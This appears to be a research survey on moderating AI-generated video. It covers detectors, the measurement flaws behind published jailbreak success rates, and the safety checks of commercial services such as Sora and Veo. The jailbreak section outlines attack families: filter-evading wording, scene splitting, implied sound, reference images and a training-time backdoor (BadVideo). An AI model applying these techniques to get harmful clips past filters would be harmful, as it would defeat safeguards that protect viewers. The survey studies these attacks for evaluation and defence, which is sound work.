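Adding sound improved accuracy on every dataset by 6 to 13 percentage points. Some of the gain may come from words, because Whisper, the speech-recognition model that supplies the sound features, could recover speech that the transcript got wrong. On DeHate, the largest dataset, the full detector was only about 5 points more accurate than calling every video harmless, so high accuracy on one collection of hateful videos doesn't guarantee useful results on another.

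Dividing a video into segments also helps detect short hateful remarks. *Multimodal Hate Detection Using Dual-Stream Graph Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a small amount of hateful content can make a whole video hateful, yet most detectors that combine several inputs treat all content alike. It proposes scoring parts of the video separately and giving more weight to the hateful ones.

Another approach, used by Li and colleagues, turns the sound into text that describes tone and background sounds as well as recording the words. Their detector uses these descriptions, the transcript and 60 frames to choose a broad category of possible harm, then checks the video again using rules and examples for that category. Its accuracy was 91.1%, compared with 74.3% for the same underlying model given only the frames and transcript. The gain can't be credited to the sound descriptions alone, because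 the second check also contributed. Written descriptions can also lose timing. "Laughter in the background" fits both versions of the clip of the pupil, unless the description records when the laughter starts.

These detectors were developed on videos people had posted online, and the hateful-video studies cover only one type of harm. Generated clips may differ in ways that affect detection, for example if the voices have an unnatural tone or the sounds don't quite match the action. A service would need to test such a detector on its own generator's output, with the soundtrack included, before relying on it.

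## What have known jailbreaks shown, and can their success rates be trusted?

Researchers test video filters by trying to get past them, and their published attack success rates run from under 10% to over 80%. Much of that spread comes from differences between the tests, especially in how many tries the researchers allowed and what they counted as a harmful video.

### The known families

The jailbreaks differ in which check failed:

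- Some use wording that the text filter doesn't recognise, as in *T2V-OptJail* (2025), which reports a success rate 11.4% above the previous best when GPT-4 judges the videos and 10.0% above it when people do.
- Some requests consist of parts that are each harmless, and SceneSplit, the method in *Jailbreaking on Text-to-Video Models via Scene Splitting Strategy* (2025), reached average success rates of 68.6% to 84.1% this way on five commercial models.
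- Others leave the harmful part unsaid and let the generator fill it in, which according to *Two Frames Matter* (2026) raises success on commercial services by up to 12%.
- The harmful idea can also come from an implied sound, as in *SPARK* (2025), which reports a 23% improvement on commercial models, or partly from a reference image, as in *RunawayEvil* (2025), which reports beating earlier methods by 58.5% to 79%.
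- Finally, someone can tamper with the model in training so that it hides harmful content in ordinary videos, and *BadVideo* (2025) reports "high" success against per-frame moderation, without a figure in its abstract.

These percentages measure different things. SceneSplit's are success rates. *TEAR*, by He, Hou and colleagues, also reports a success rate, of over 80%, for an automated system that writes innocuous-looking requests. The 12% in *Two Frames Matter* is a lead of 12 percentage points on one service, where the method scored 60% and its closest rival 48%. On another service the lead was one point. *Between Safe Boundaries* (2026) reports an average relative gain of 18.6% on commercial models including Veo 3.1 and Sora 2. If the rival's rate were 50%, that gain would be about 9 points.

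The T2V-OptJail figures match its lead on Open-Sora, where it gained most. Open-Sora was the only open model of the four tested, and the "previous best" there was the benchmark's own set of requests. On the three commercial services, T2V-OptJail led by 8 to 10 points, as judged by GPT-4.

### One jailbreak, many success rates

Several video studies use DACA, a 2023 jailbreak for still-image generators, for comparison, so it shows how much the test matters. One of them, *SafeCA* (2026), tests a defence built into the generator. Another, *TempQ-Jail* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), runs six published methods on the open model CogVideoX with the same text filter and judge.

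| Test | Conditions | DACA's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| *T2V-OptJail* | Four models, GPT-4 as judge | 7.3% to 22.3% |
| *Two Frames Matter* | Four commercial services | 27% to 33% |
| *SafeCA* | Without and with the added defence | 25.6% and 9.5% |
| Fang and colleagues | Five tries and ten tries | 55.4% and 72.9% |

The ranking of attacks also changes between papers. In the T2V-OptJail paper, DACA does far worse than T2V-OptJail on every model. In the comparison by Fang and colleagues, the two are nearly level after five tries, at 55.4% and 57.1%.

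SceneSplit, by contrast, succeeded on only 18.3% of requests within five tries and 35.7% within ten, far below the rates its developers published. The published rates may still be right, because the clips in the new comparison had 17 frames and lasted about two seconds, which leaves little room for a series of scenes. In 83.7% of SceneSplit's tries, the request got past the text filter but the resulting video was safe, so the filter wasn't the main obstacle, and a stronger generator might have followed the same requests.

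The comparison also has no row for the plain requests, so it can't show whether any of the six methods improved on them. All the clips used one fixed seed, and repeating a plain request with a fixed seed would give the same clip.

### How a lucky seed becomes a success rate

Suppose someone tries 13 wordings of a request, renders each one once, and keeps any that gets a harmful clip past the filter. If each clip succeeds 7.5% of the time and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is

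1 − (1 − 0.075)¹³ ≈ 0.64.

The winning wording looks very effective, but it is no better than the other 12 and just got a lucky seed. Rendering it again from that seed won't reveal this, because it will produce the same clip. With a new seed, the chance of success goes back to 7.5%.

Cao and colleagues' automated search appeared to succeed on 46.7% of requests when they scored it on the same seed it had used to choose the wording, but on four fresh seeds it succeeded on 7.5% of clips. Plain requests succeeded 11.7% of the time in the first test and 5.3% in the second.

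Seed reuse probably explains only part of the drop. The first figures come from an early run with 60 requests and the second from 123, and the researchers had also changed the search to average its scores over two seeds. The plain request's success rate also fell by more than half, although it involves no choice of seed. The search's rate fell about sixfold, which leaves roughly a threefold drop that seed selection could explain.

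The inflated figure is relevant to someone who wants a single harmful clip and is willing to make 13, since they may not care whether the wording would work again. But the fair comparison is with 13 tries of the plain request. At 5.3% per clip, at least one of those tries would succeed up to about 51% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because some requests almost never work however often someone repeats them.

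Cao and colleagues warn that other feedback-guided searches, including T2V-OptJail, could have the same problem if they use the same clips for both selection and reporting. They didn't re-run T2V-OptJail, so nobody knows how much of its lead would remain with fresh seeds.

SceneSplit's results depend heavily on the number of tries. The full method allows up to 15 per request and had a 78.2% success rate on Veo 2. With one try, the rate was 42.7%, against 33.1% for the plain request. The paper's main table compares the 15-try result with the same 33.1%, so most of the apparent 45-point lead comes from comparing up to 15 tries with one.

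But luck can't easily account for all of SceneSplit's gain. Up to five fresh rewordings, made without feedback from earlier tries, raised success only from 42.7% to 46.4%. With feedback, five tries raised it to 60.9%. The feedback therefore seems to have helped, although the study doesn't report whether the successful requests worked again on new seeds.

Research on language models has run into the same problem. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe a study that rated one jailbreak more effective than another after giving the first 392 chances per request and the second only one. In their own experiment, they sent plain harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, and 83% of the requests got at least one answer that the judge counted as a success. The best elaborate jailbreak in an earlier study of that model had scored 88%,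 with a slightly different judge.

Testing only one version of a jailbreak can also understate the risk. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) compares the success rate of the best single version with the share of requests on which at least one tested version worked. The second figure was 18 to 33 percentage points higher.

### Does elaborate wording help?

In the matched comparison by Cao and colleagues, no elaborate wording succeeded significantly more often than the plain request, but the sample was small and their search had the highest success rate. The word list blocked very few of the plain requests, so rewording could rarely help a request get past it. Rewording might help more against a service with a stronger text filter.

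Results from *Two Frames Matter* support this for some kinds of content. They cover Pixverse, Hailuo, Kling and Seedance, with 50 requests per category. The ranges show the lowest and highest rates among the four services:

| Category | Plain request | Reworded request |
|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 14% to 32% | 84% to 96% |
| Sequential action | 48% to 60% | 54% to 70% |

Rewording greatly increased the success rate for pornography, probably because the plain requests contained words that text filters could catch. For sequential action, about half of the plain requests already worked, and on three of the four services rewording added only two or three successes out of 50. So rewording matters most when the harm is easy to name, and it may matter little for harm that unfolds over time.

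Rewording a request can also make it less likely to succeed. Ring-A-Bell, another method from image generation, had average success rates of 15% to 28% on the same four services, compared with 28% to 35% for the plain requests. Ma and colleagues found that both jailbreak methods they tried lowered video quality, and suggest that the generators had trouble following the altered text.

### What the judge counts

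*Two Frames Matter* takes a still every half second from each five-second clip. If GPT-4o labels any still unsafe, the whole video counts as unsafe. Per-frame filters use the same rule, so a clip of a child reaching toward a hot stove would count as a failed attack if every still looked safe.

Every success under this rule includes at least one still that looked harmful by itself, so the rates for sequential action measure visibly harmful frames, not harm that depends on the order of frames. The rates are evidence that the services' text filters missed the request and that their output checks, if they had any, missed or allowed a harmful frame. A per-frame check using GPT-4o on the same stills would have blocked these clips. The paper acknowledges that its rule can miss brief harm between stills and can be too strict on borderline cases.

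This limits what the wider literature can show about order. *TempJail* (2026) observes that existing jailbreaks mostly aim at harmful static content in a few frames. This claim helps justify the paper's own method, which is meant to fill that gap, but the judging rules support the claim.

A judge that receives all the stills together can at least compare them. Miao and colleagues set up GPT-4 this way, and the SceneSplit and T2V-OptJail papers follow their method. But at one still per second, the judge sees only about three pictures from a three-second clip. SceneSplit's threshold for success is 60 out of 100. The judge's instructions define 60 as content that partly meets the definition of unsafe and may be ambiguous, so a video counted as a success can be a doubtful case.

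Fang and colleagues also report a stricter rate, which requires the harmful event to persist over time. It lowers SceneSplit's five-try result from 18.3% to 12.9% and T2V-OptJail's from 57.1% to 44.3%. Excluding videos that show something harmful only briefly may be reasonable when testing whether a jailbreak produced the intended event, but a brief obscene gesture in a children's cartoon is still harmful. Persistence also isn't evidence that the harm depends on order, since a gory image held for two seconds would meet the requirement.

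The loosest rule would count any request that the filter lets through as a success. In the same comparison, the text filter blocked none of the requests made with the *Two Frames Matter* method, so that rule would give the method a 100% success rate, even though only 2.2% of its attempts produced the intended harm and kept it on screen. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar gap with language models. Requests translated into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a refusal phrase counted, but 2.7% of the time when another model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. Many of the answers only translated the request back into English.

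Even with a sensible rule, the judge makes mistakes, and these can distort a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation as

measured rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate).

If two generators each produce harmful video half the time, a judge that is right 80% of the time on both can still make the second look clearly less safe. With a recall of 76% and a false-positive rate of 16% on the first generator, the judge labels 46% of the videos harmful. With a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30% on the second, it labels 60% harmful.

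*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges' verdicts with people's on 596 language-model answers. Three general chat models used as judges had recalls (the share of successful jailbreaks they caught) from 6% to 65%, so the same answers would have produced very different success rates depending on the judge.

More tries per request give the judge more chances to mistake a harmless clip for a successful jailbreak. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless clips would report a success for about 23% of requests after 13 tries, even if every clip were harmless. Such errors can change how jailbreaks rank. In one of the language-model tests in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the jailbreak that relied on many samples had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after a correction for the judge's precision.

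### What a comparable test must report

Two success rates are comparable only if the tests behind them are similar enough, and readers need these details to check:

- Seeds and tries. The paper should give the number of clips per request and score the chosen wording on seeds that played no part in choosing it. The plain request needs the same number of tries.
- The judge. This means the model, its instructions, the stills it receives and the threshold. Readers also need to know whether one bad still is enough, because that decides whether the test can measure order-dependent harm at all.
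- A human check on the same clips, with precision and recall. Similar averages aren't enough. For T2V-OptJail on Open-Sora, GPT-4 and people gave overall rates of 67.1% and 68.7%, but for coherent-contextual requests the rates were 64% and 54%.
- The filters in place, for both the request and the finished video. Adding one defence in *SafeCA* cut the strongest attack from 61.1% to 20.5%. Fang and colleagues describe a text filter but no filter on the output, so their rates can't show how many clips a per-frame check would have stopped.
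- Harmless controls, mixed in with the other clips so that the judge can't tell which are which. The supposedly harmful requests need checking too. In one set that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, only one of ten "harmful" political requests clearly broke the policy it was meant to test.

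## How well do detectors that read the whole sequence work?

Several research groups have built detectors that examine many frames of a clip before classifying it. On test clips resembling their training data, these detectors find much more harm than per-frame checks. They do worse on unfamiliar clips, and some also flag a lot of harmless video, which is often hard to see from the headline scores.

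### Squeezing a clip into one summary

The simplest design turns the frames into lists of numbers, combines the lists over time, and passes the result to a classifier with a fixed set of categories. It is fast because it generates no text. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the detector VSG-Safe, object that a single summary does not preserve who did what to whom, and that unrelated footage weakens any remaining signal of harm.

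Zhang and colleagues tested a violence detector that reads the whole sequence, based on the video network ViViT. It correctly classified 82% of the clips in a collection of filmed violence but only 56% of the generated clips in their own collection, where guessing would give about 50%. The second test is a little unfair because it includes sexual content and self-harm, which a violence detector isn't designed to detect. But they report that it also misjudged violent actions.

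### Checking frames against a written policy

A classifier with fixed categories is hard to adapt when a service changes its rules. A video-language guard model receives the rules as text along with the frames, so the service can edit the rules without training a new classifier. *SafeWatch* (Chen, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) describes an early guard model of this kind.

SafeWatch first uses a small network to divide the video into events that may contain unsafe behaviour, and takes one frame from each. It then processes the rules separately and in parallel, giving them all equivalent positions so that their order doesn't change the verdict. A model that reads a long rulebook from top to bottom tends to give some rules more weight because of where they appear. Processing the rules separately also takes less computation than processing them as one long text.

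In the last step before its verdict, SafeWatch discards most of the picture. It represents each frame as a few hundred tokens, each covering a small patch, and measures how strongly each token relates to each rule. Suppose a patch showing a knife has raw scores of 6 for the rule on violence, 3 for illegal activity and 1 for sexual content. Dividing by the total gives shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. SafeWatch averages these shares over all the patches to find which rules matter for the video, and keeps more patches for those rules. It then writes a description, a yes or no for each rule, and an explanation.

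Chen and colleagues trained SafeWatch on more than 2 million filmed and generated videos. Several AI models had labelled each video by discussing it until they agreed. The researchers report a 28.2% improvement over earlier detectors on their own test set, with about 10% less computation.

The SafeWatch paper reports that one frame per event gave the best balance of accuracy and speed. This makes sense for harm that is visible throughout an event, but it could be a serious weakness for harm that builds up. If the network treats a child's whole reach toward a hot stove as one event, SafeWatch will judge it from one still. Discarding patches carries a similar risk, because a stove in an early frame may look irrelevant to every rule until the hand gets close.

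### A quick look first, then a slow one

Most videos are easy to judge, so running a large model at full length on every one wastes computation. *SafeLens* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) uses a quick stage for easy clips and a slow stage for the rest.

The quick stage takes 2 to 20 frames, at most one per second, and runs them through a small model with 2 billion parameters. A tiny classifier, called a probe, then uses the model's internal numbers, rather than any written output, to give a probability for each of seven categories, including "safe". This takes about 0.04 seconds. If the top probability is at least 0.9, that category is the verdict.

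If the probe instead assigns a probability of 0.55 to violence and 0.40 to safe, SafeLens captions each frame separately, adds the captions and the probe's probabilities to the policy text, and has the model reason in writing before it decides. This slow stage takes about 5 seconds. In one example, the model first classified a video of a woman dancing in a revealing dress as sexual content, then changed its verdict to safe once the captions identified the room as a dance studio.

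On the filmed videos used for tuning, SafeLens's quick stage settled 67% of cases and was right in 95% of those. The other 5% were confident errors that never reached the slow stage. These could easily include harmful videos in which every frame looks like ordinary kitchen footage, but the SafeLens tests didn't measure such cases separately.

Nahin and colleagues trained SafeLens on SafeWatch's public data, after finding wrong labels in it. For instance, one video with unverified medical claims was marked safe. They estimated how training on each video would affect the model's errors on a separate set, and dropped those expected to increase the errors. This reduced the dataset from roughly 120,000 videos to 48,337. Training on the smaller set gave an average accuracy of 76.7%, compared with 73.9% for the full set and 73.0% for a random selection of the same size.

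The table shows results on 535 generated clips, averaging about six seconds long, and on 1,004 filmed videos that were not used in training or tuning. Accuracy is the average over the seven categories.

| Detector | Accuracy, generated | Safe clips flagged, generated | Accuracy, filmed | Safe clips flagged, filmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeWatch | 59.5% | 9.2% | 53.4% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 9.2% | 54.5% | 9.2% |
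| Gemma4-31B | 62.9% | 12.9% | 51.8% | 9.3% |
| SafeLens, quick stage only | 73.1% | 12.4% | Not reported | Not reported |
| SafeLens, both stages | 76.7% | 20.5% | 83.7% | 9.5% |

These accuracies understate how much harm each detector would block, because labelling a violent clip "extreme" counts as an error even though a service would still stop the clip. The false alarms are more worrying, since SafeLens has the highest accuracy on generated video but flags one safe clip in five, more than twice as many as SafeWatch. General-purpose models have improved since GPT-5.4, so its row no longer reflects what a service could buy.

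### Rewarding the right set of labels

SafeLens gives each video only one label, but a video of a robbery at gunpoint is both violent and illegal. Yang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Multi-label Video Safety Detection via Adaptive Tversky Policy Optimization*, train a model to find every category that applies.

They first train it briefly on the correct labels. Then, in the reinforcement-learning stage, the model writes eight answers for each video, and training favours the answers with the highest reward:

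reward = correct labels / (correct labels + α × wrong labels + β × missed labels).

For the robbery, the answer "illegal" has one correct label and misses one. With both weights set to 1, its reward is 1/2. The answer "illegal, violent and abusive" has two correct labels and one wrong one, so its reward is 2/3. A service for children might raise β, the weight on missed labels, to 1.5 and lower α, the weight on wrong labels, to 0.5. The rewards then become 0.40 and 0.80, so a wrong label reduces the reward less than a missed one.

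Developers choose a target ratio of missed labels to wrong ones, and the system adjusts these weights during training whenever the model drifts from that target. A target of 0.2 gave 87% recall and 66% precision, counted over individual labels, while a target of 5 gave 68% recall and 79% precision. Fixed weights didn't give this kind of control. Pushing for high recall on extremist content raised it from 79% to 95% but cut precision from 80% to 32%.

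The training set had 11,036 videos from SafeWatch's collection, all under two minutes long. The model reads one frame per second. With all harmful categories merged into one, its F1 was 94.8% on filmed videos and 93.3% on generated ones. SafeWatch scored 89.0% on the same filmed videos.

Those figures look excellent, but 650 of the 820 filmed test videos are harmful. A detector that flagged every video would have an F1 of

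2 × 650 / (650 + 820) ≈ 88.4%,

so SafeWatch's 89.0% is barely better than blocking everything. The new method clearly does better than that, but its F1 still leaves the false-positive rate open. A score of 94.8% is compatible with flagging none of the 170 harmless videos or as many as 71 of them, which would be 42%. Yang and colleagues don't report the actual rate.

Training also affected filmed and generated video differently. Yang and colleagues measured the overlap between predicted and correct labels as the number of labels in both sets divided by the number in either. Extending the ordinary training from one round to three raised this overlap from 44% to 68% on filmed videos but lowered it from 66% to 62% on generated ones, which are rarer in the training data. A service that checks its own generator's output could therefore make its detector worse by training it further on filmed video.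 The reinforcement-learning method avoided this problem, with an overlap of about 75% on both.

### Keeping track of people and objects

VSG-Safe works differently from a guard model. It builds a scene graph, a record of the people and objects in a video, their attributes, and the relations between them. In the knife example from earlier, the camera moves from a man holding a knife to a close-up of the blade, and then to a woman shielding herself. VSG-Safe would handle the scene roughly like this:

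1. It outlines the man and the knife in the opening shot and gives each a number. In the close-up, it compares the blade with everything recorded so far and reuses the knife's number. If it gave the blade a new number, the link between the knife and the man would break.
2. A model that describes images adds attributes to each outlined person or object, such as "metal" for the knife.
3. When the woman appears, the system adds her to the graph. It compares her movements and position over time with those of the man and the knife, even though they were on screen at different moments.
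4. It records that the man holds the knife and the knife points toward the woman. Together these support a further relation, that the man threatens the woman.
5. Two small networks then examine the graph. One looks mainly at attributes, such as nudity or blood, and the other at relations. A learned weight *g* combines their results as *g* × relations + (1 − *g*) × attributes, and a final step classifies the video.

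The graph carries over from frame to frame, so the knife should stay in it through a few seconds of unrelated footage. Zhang and colleagues tested this by inserting irrelevant frames. Accuracy stayed at about 94% even when they added one after every original frame.

A wrong entry in the graph can still lead to a wrong verdict. The system sometimes mistook a remote control for a gun pointed at someone. It can also miss an object that appears only briefly, so it may be poor at detecting harm that lasts a fraction of a second.

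### What a score of 97.62% shows

Zhang and colleagues built their own test set because the main existing one, UGVD, contains only very short clips whose harm is visible in single frames. They studied real videos, wrote prompts based on the patterns they found, and used commercial generators to make 340 clips averaging 150 frames, half of them harmful. VSG-Safe's F1 was 97.62% on the full set and 96.84% on continuous and discontinuous takes, the clips whose harm spans several frames. The table compares its F1 with that of seven existing detectors.

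| Detector | Camera shot | Continuous take | Discontinuous take | UGVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 91.6% | 30.4% | 37.6% | 38.1% |
| MHSC | 93.1% | 9.0% | 14.5% | 31.2% |
| NSFW JS | 65.0% | 34.4% | 41.0% | 50.0% |
| ViViT | 49.0% | 39.7% | 42.1% | 44.2% |
| Tencent's CI | 89.6% | 32.5% | 34.7% | 41.3% |
| UGCG-Guard | 93.1% | 64.2% | 61.3% | 63.7% |
| Qwen-VL | 98.6% | 78.3% | 73.7% | 52.1% |
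| VSG-Safe | 100% | 97.4% | 96.2% | 78.5% |

The Q16 row supports Cao and colleagues' finding that this image classifier misses harm spread over time. On clips that a different team made with different generators, Q16 caught 84% of the harmful camera shots but only 21% of the harmful continuous takes. The general-purpose model Qwen-VL did far better without special training.

VSG-Safe's own results are harder to interpret. Its overall scores correspond to missing 5 of 169 harmful clips and flagging 3 of 166 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of about 1.8%. Those 335 clips are nearly the whole collection, and the paper doesn't specify which clips trained the system and which tested it. If the two sets overlap, the scores are too high. The other detectors ran as released, without training on clips like these, so part of VSG-Safe's lead may come from training on similar clips.

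The UGVD column suggests that VSG-Safe works better on familiar footage. Its F1 on UGVD was only 78.5%, even though every UGVD clip is a camera shot, the type on which it scored 100% in its own collection. Harm across frames can't explain the drop, but poor image quality might, since UGVD comes from an older open model and many of its people and objects are blurred. Either way, a service with a different generator shouldn't expect 97%.

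VSG-Safe did better in further tests. It was 94.6% accurate on 3,007 new clips containing people, objects, attributes or relations missing from the first set. However, these clips were made the same way as the first set, and some of the new elements were close to old ones, such as a slap in place of a punch. VSG-Safe also correctly classified 99.7% of filmed clips in a pornography test and 97.4% in a violence test. Qwen-VL scored within about a percentage point of VSG-Safe on both, so those tests provide little evidence about the value of the graph.

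The best evidence that the graph helps comes from removing parts of it. Accuracy fell by 36 percentage points without the relations and by 17 without the attributes. When other classifiers were given the complete graph as text, the language model BERT had an F1 of 92.4% and GPT-4o had 99.4%, both higher than VSG-Safe's own networks. Performance therefore seems to depend more on the graph than on the choice of classifier. VSG-Safe's classifier is much smaller than GPT-4o, which is a good reason to prefer it when cost matters.

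### Accuracy, false alarms and cost

| Detector | Training videos | Frames read | Result on generated video | Harmless videos flagged | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeWatch | Over 2 million | One per event | 59.5% average accuracy | 9.2% generated, 4.2% filmed | About 10% less than earlier guards |
| SafeLens | 48,337 | 2 to 20, at most one per second | 76.7% average accuracy | 20.5% generated, 9.5% filmed | 1.76 seconds per clip |
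| Yang and colleagues' method | 11,036 | One per second | F1 of 93.3% | Not reported | Not reported |
| VSG-Safe | Not stated | The full sequence | F1 of 97.6% on its own set, 78.5% on UGVD | 1.8% on its own set | 0.124 seconds per frame |

Readers can't rank the detectors by the results column, because the rows use different measures and different clips. SafeWatch, SafeLens and the method by Yang and colleagues were also trained and tested on videos from the same collection. On 500 filmed videos from a different collection, a version of the model by Yang and colleagues had an F1 of 84.0%, compared with 95.3% on test videos from the collection it was trained on.

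The detectors' running times differ by more than the table suggests. At 0.124 seconds per frame, VSG-Safe would need about 12 seconds for a 97-frame clip. Q16 took 0.008 seconds per frame in the same comparison, so it would score eight frames in less than a tenth of a second. SafeLens's 1.76 seconds is an average on a top-end data-centre processor, and a clip that needs the slow stage takes about three times as long. A few extra seconds may be acceptable for a service that already spends much longer generating each clip, but could be too long for a platform that has to check every upload.

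A detector that reads a sequence can also miss harm that falls between the frames it samples. At one frame per second, the chance of catching an obscene gesture that lasts a quarter of a second is only about one in four. Services could catch more of these gestures with little extra computation by also running a per-frame check on many more frames. SafeLens samples at most 20 frames, so the gaps between them widen as videos get longer.

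### Do these detectors use the order of events?

The tests by Sadhu and Cooper suggested that a model can receive frames in order and make little use of that order. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites similar evidence from TOMATO, a 2024 benchmark that found a 57.3% gap between people and models.

All four detectors have been tested on both filmed and generated video. Zhang and colleagues, Nahin and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues didn't include shuffled or reversed clips when they tested their own detectors, and the last two teams didn't include them when they retested SafeWatch. Cao and colleagues did test their proof-of-concept detector on shuffled clips, and in one example its score fell from 0.76 to 0.46, but this detector is a general model given suitable instructions rather than a specialised detector like the other four.

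Judging by its design, SafeWatch can use the order of events, but probably not the direction of a movement within one event. VSG-Safe includes each frame's position when it works out relations, so it could in principle tell reaching from pulling away. But its final classifier receives only the graph, which has a vocabulary of just 27 relations, so it can't tell the two movements apart if both are recorded as "near the stove".

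One result from Yang and colleagues suggests that the benchmarks rarely require a detector to use the order of frames. They tested Video-R1, a model whose developers trained it to reason about time by comparing its performance on ordered and shuffled frames. It did no better than the model it started from, with a label overlap of 40.0% compared with 40.7%. The training may not have carried over to safety. Another possible explanation is that most videos in the collection are recognisably violent or sexual in any order, so reasoning better about time would help little. In that case, a high score on such a benchmark would be weak evidence that a detector can catch order-dependent harm.

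### Does a guard need to write out its reasoning?

SafeLens's slow stage, the model by Yang and colleagues, and GuardReasoner-Omni all write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. This is slow, and Na (2026) argues in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* that it does not improve accuracy on text.

Earlier comparisons of models with and without written reasoning usually varied other things too, such as model size and training data. Na trained the same small Llama model twice on the same 127,465 examples, once to write its reasoning before the verdict and once to write only the verdict. The average F1 was 81.35% with reasoning and 81.42% without it. With another model, T5, reasoning lowered F1 from 80.0% to 73.0%. Na also trained LeanGuard, a classifier with 395 million parameters that generates no text. Its F1 was 82.9%, slightly higher than that of two published reasoning guards several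 times its size, and it used about a hundredth of the computation.

Na suggests that the guard's verdict is already fixed before the reasoning begins. Having a guard write its reasoning several times for each input and taking the majority verdict changed the result for only 5% of inputs. That isn't conclusive, because sound reasoning should also reach the same answer each time. A more direct test measured the model's internal confidence that the text was harmful as it wrote. That confidence was about 0.67 near the start and still about 0.67 at the verdict.

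The reasoning guard's practical disadvantage is clearest at strict thresholds. With false positives held to 1%, it caught 10.1% of harmful text, while LeanGuard caught 44.8%. Na attributes this to the reasoning guard's scores, which cluster near 0 or 1 after it has written out reasoning for one side, leaving few intermediate scores for a threshold to separate. Yang and colleagues found a similar problem on video. When they trained a version of their model with fixed weights, moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 left recall at 73.58%. They had to train separate versions to get different balances of misses and false alarms.

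It is less clear whether the accuracy result carries over to video. Na's task was to label short texts. Na expects reasoning to help more when a decision takes several steps, and names moderation of combined text and images as something still to test. Judging the example of the man with the knife seems to take several steps. VSG-Safe became much less accurate without relations, which shows that intermediate steps can matter for video, although it stores them in a graph and doesn't write them out as an argument.

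SafeLens offers the closest comparison on video. Adding its slow stage, which reasons in writing, raised the number of generated clips classified correctly from about 412 to 424 out of 535. It correctly classified about 18 more misinformation clips and 5 more abuse clips, but wrongly flagged about 12 more safe ones. On the filmed videos used for tuning, the slow stage alone averaged 81.9% accuracy and the quick stage 82.0%. The written reasoning therefore mostly traded misses for false alarms, with a small net gain on one of the two sets.

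The model's reasoning isn't always informative. For one video of a phone screen showing text, the model changed its verdict from safe to misinformation after receiving the probe's probabilities, and its explanation cited the probe's 0.641 for misinformation as a reason. Without the captions and probabilities, the slow stage's accuracy on generated clips fell to 69.7%, below the quick stage's 73.1%. This result may understate how well a model can reason from frames alone, because this one was trained with the captions and probabilities.

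None of these video studies repeats Na's controlled comparison, in which only the written reasoning changes. But they suggest that training a guard to explain its verdicts can improve it even if it doesn't write an explanation every time. PerceptGuard, the guard for combined text, pictures and sound, caught more harmful requests after learning to write explanations, and it can leave the explanations out in use. SafeLens's quick stage also relies on a model trained on written reasoning, and it reaches most of the full system's accuracy in 0.04 seconds without writing any text.

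## What do commercial services check, and what has got through?

OpenAI, Google and Runway all say they check both requests and finished videos. They leave out most of the details that determine whether a filter can catch harm spread across frames, such as how many frames it scores and whether it considers their order.

### What OpenAI checked in Sora 2

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports that the service's safety models examined the request, frames of the finished video, a transcript of the audio and a written description of the scene. Text and image classifiers could block a request before the model rendered anything. If the request passed, classifiers for child sexual abuse material checked the output, along with what OpenAI calls a reasoning monitor, a guard model that handles several kinds of input and was trained specifically to apply OpenAI's content policies.

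The scene description and the monitor could both help detect harm that depends on the order of frames. A sentence such as "the child reaches toward the burner" records a direction of movement that no single frame shows. The proof about per-frame checks wouldn't apply to a monitor that receives several frames together and in order. But OpenAI doesn't explain whether the monitor received frames this way, how many it received, or whether the description was based on the finished clip or the request. A description based on the request would leave out anything harmful that the generator added.

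The sound check had a clearer weakness. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), the service scanned transcripts of generated speech and blocked attempts to imitate living musicians or existing works. Transcripts leave out laughter and tone of voice, so this check alone would miss the class mocking the new pupil. OpenAI concedes on the same page that perfect protection is difficult for audio. It also mentions checking "multiple video frames" but doesn't say how many.

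OpenAI published that page, with its detailed description of Sora's filter, on 23 March 2026. The next day, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the company was closing Sora, which used a lot of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it. The app and website closed on 26 April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the closing date for the API, which let other software use the model.

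### How much harm Sora's filter caught

For the system card, testers collected thousands of requests aimed at prohibited content. They ran these through a version of the generator that doesn't refuse harmful requests, graded the results, and tested whether the filter blocked them. OpenAI reports these figures, with the last column converted here from the share of harmless videos that passed:

| Category | Harmful videos blocked | Harmless videos blocked |
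|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no use of a person's likeness | 96.0% | 3.8% |
| Sexual content using a person's likeness | 98.4% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 3.0% |
| Prohibited political persuasion | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 0.9% |

These are good results for the output check alone, without the prompt filter. The false-positive rates may be lower in everyday use. If the harmless videos came from the same adversarial testing, many of them were probably borderline.

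The figures are little help in judging order-dependent harm, though, because the categories are based on subject matter. A violent scene that is obvious from one frame counts the same as one that becomes clear only from the sequence. The system card also doesn't explain who or what graded the videos. If the grader looked at the same frames as the filter, both could overlook the same harm, and the clip would be counted as harmless rather than as a miss.

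When Zou and colleagues tested Sora 2 for their work on TrajShield, it returned a video judged harmful for 90.7% of their requests. That rate could hardly exceed 5% if the output check stopped at least 95% of harmful videos. OpenAI and Zou's team probably disagree about what counts as harmful, since a fist fight may be unsafe in a benchmark but acceptable drama under OpenAI's rules. The filter may also have changed between the tests, or the benchmark may contain more of the kinds of harm that it misses. Neither figure can be taken as Sora's true miss rate without a test that applies both definitions to the same clips.

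### What Google discloses

Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines* describes what a developer sees when Veo's filters block something. If a filter blocks the request or an uploaded image, the developer gets an error message. If it blocks a finished video, the developer gets fewer videos than requested. A support code may give the reason as one of 12 categories, including violence, hate, sexual content and depictions of celebrities.

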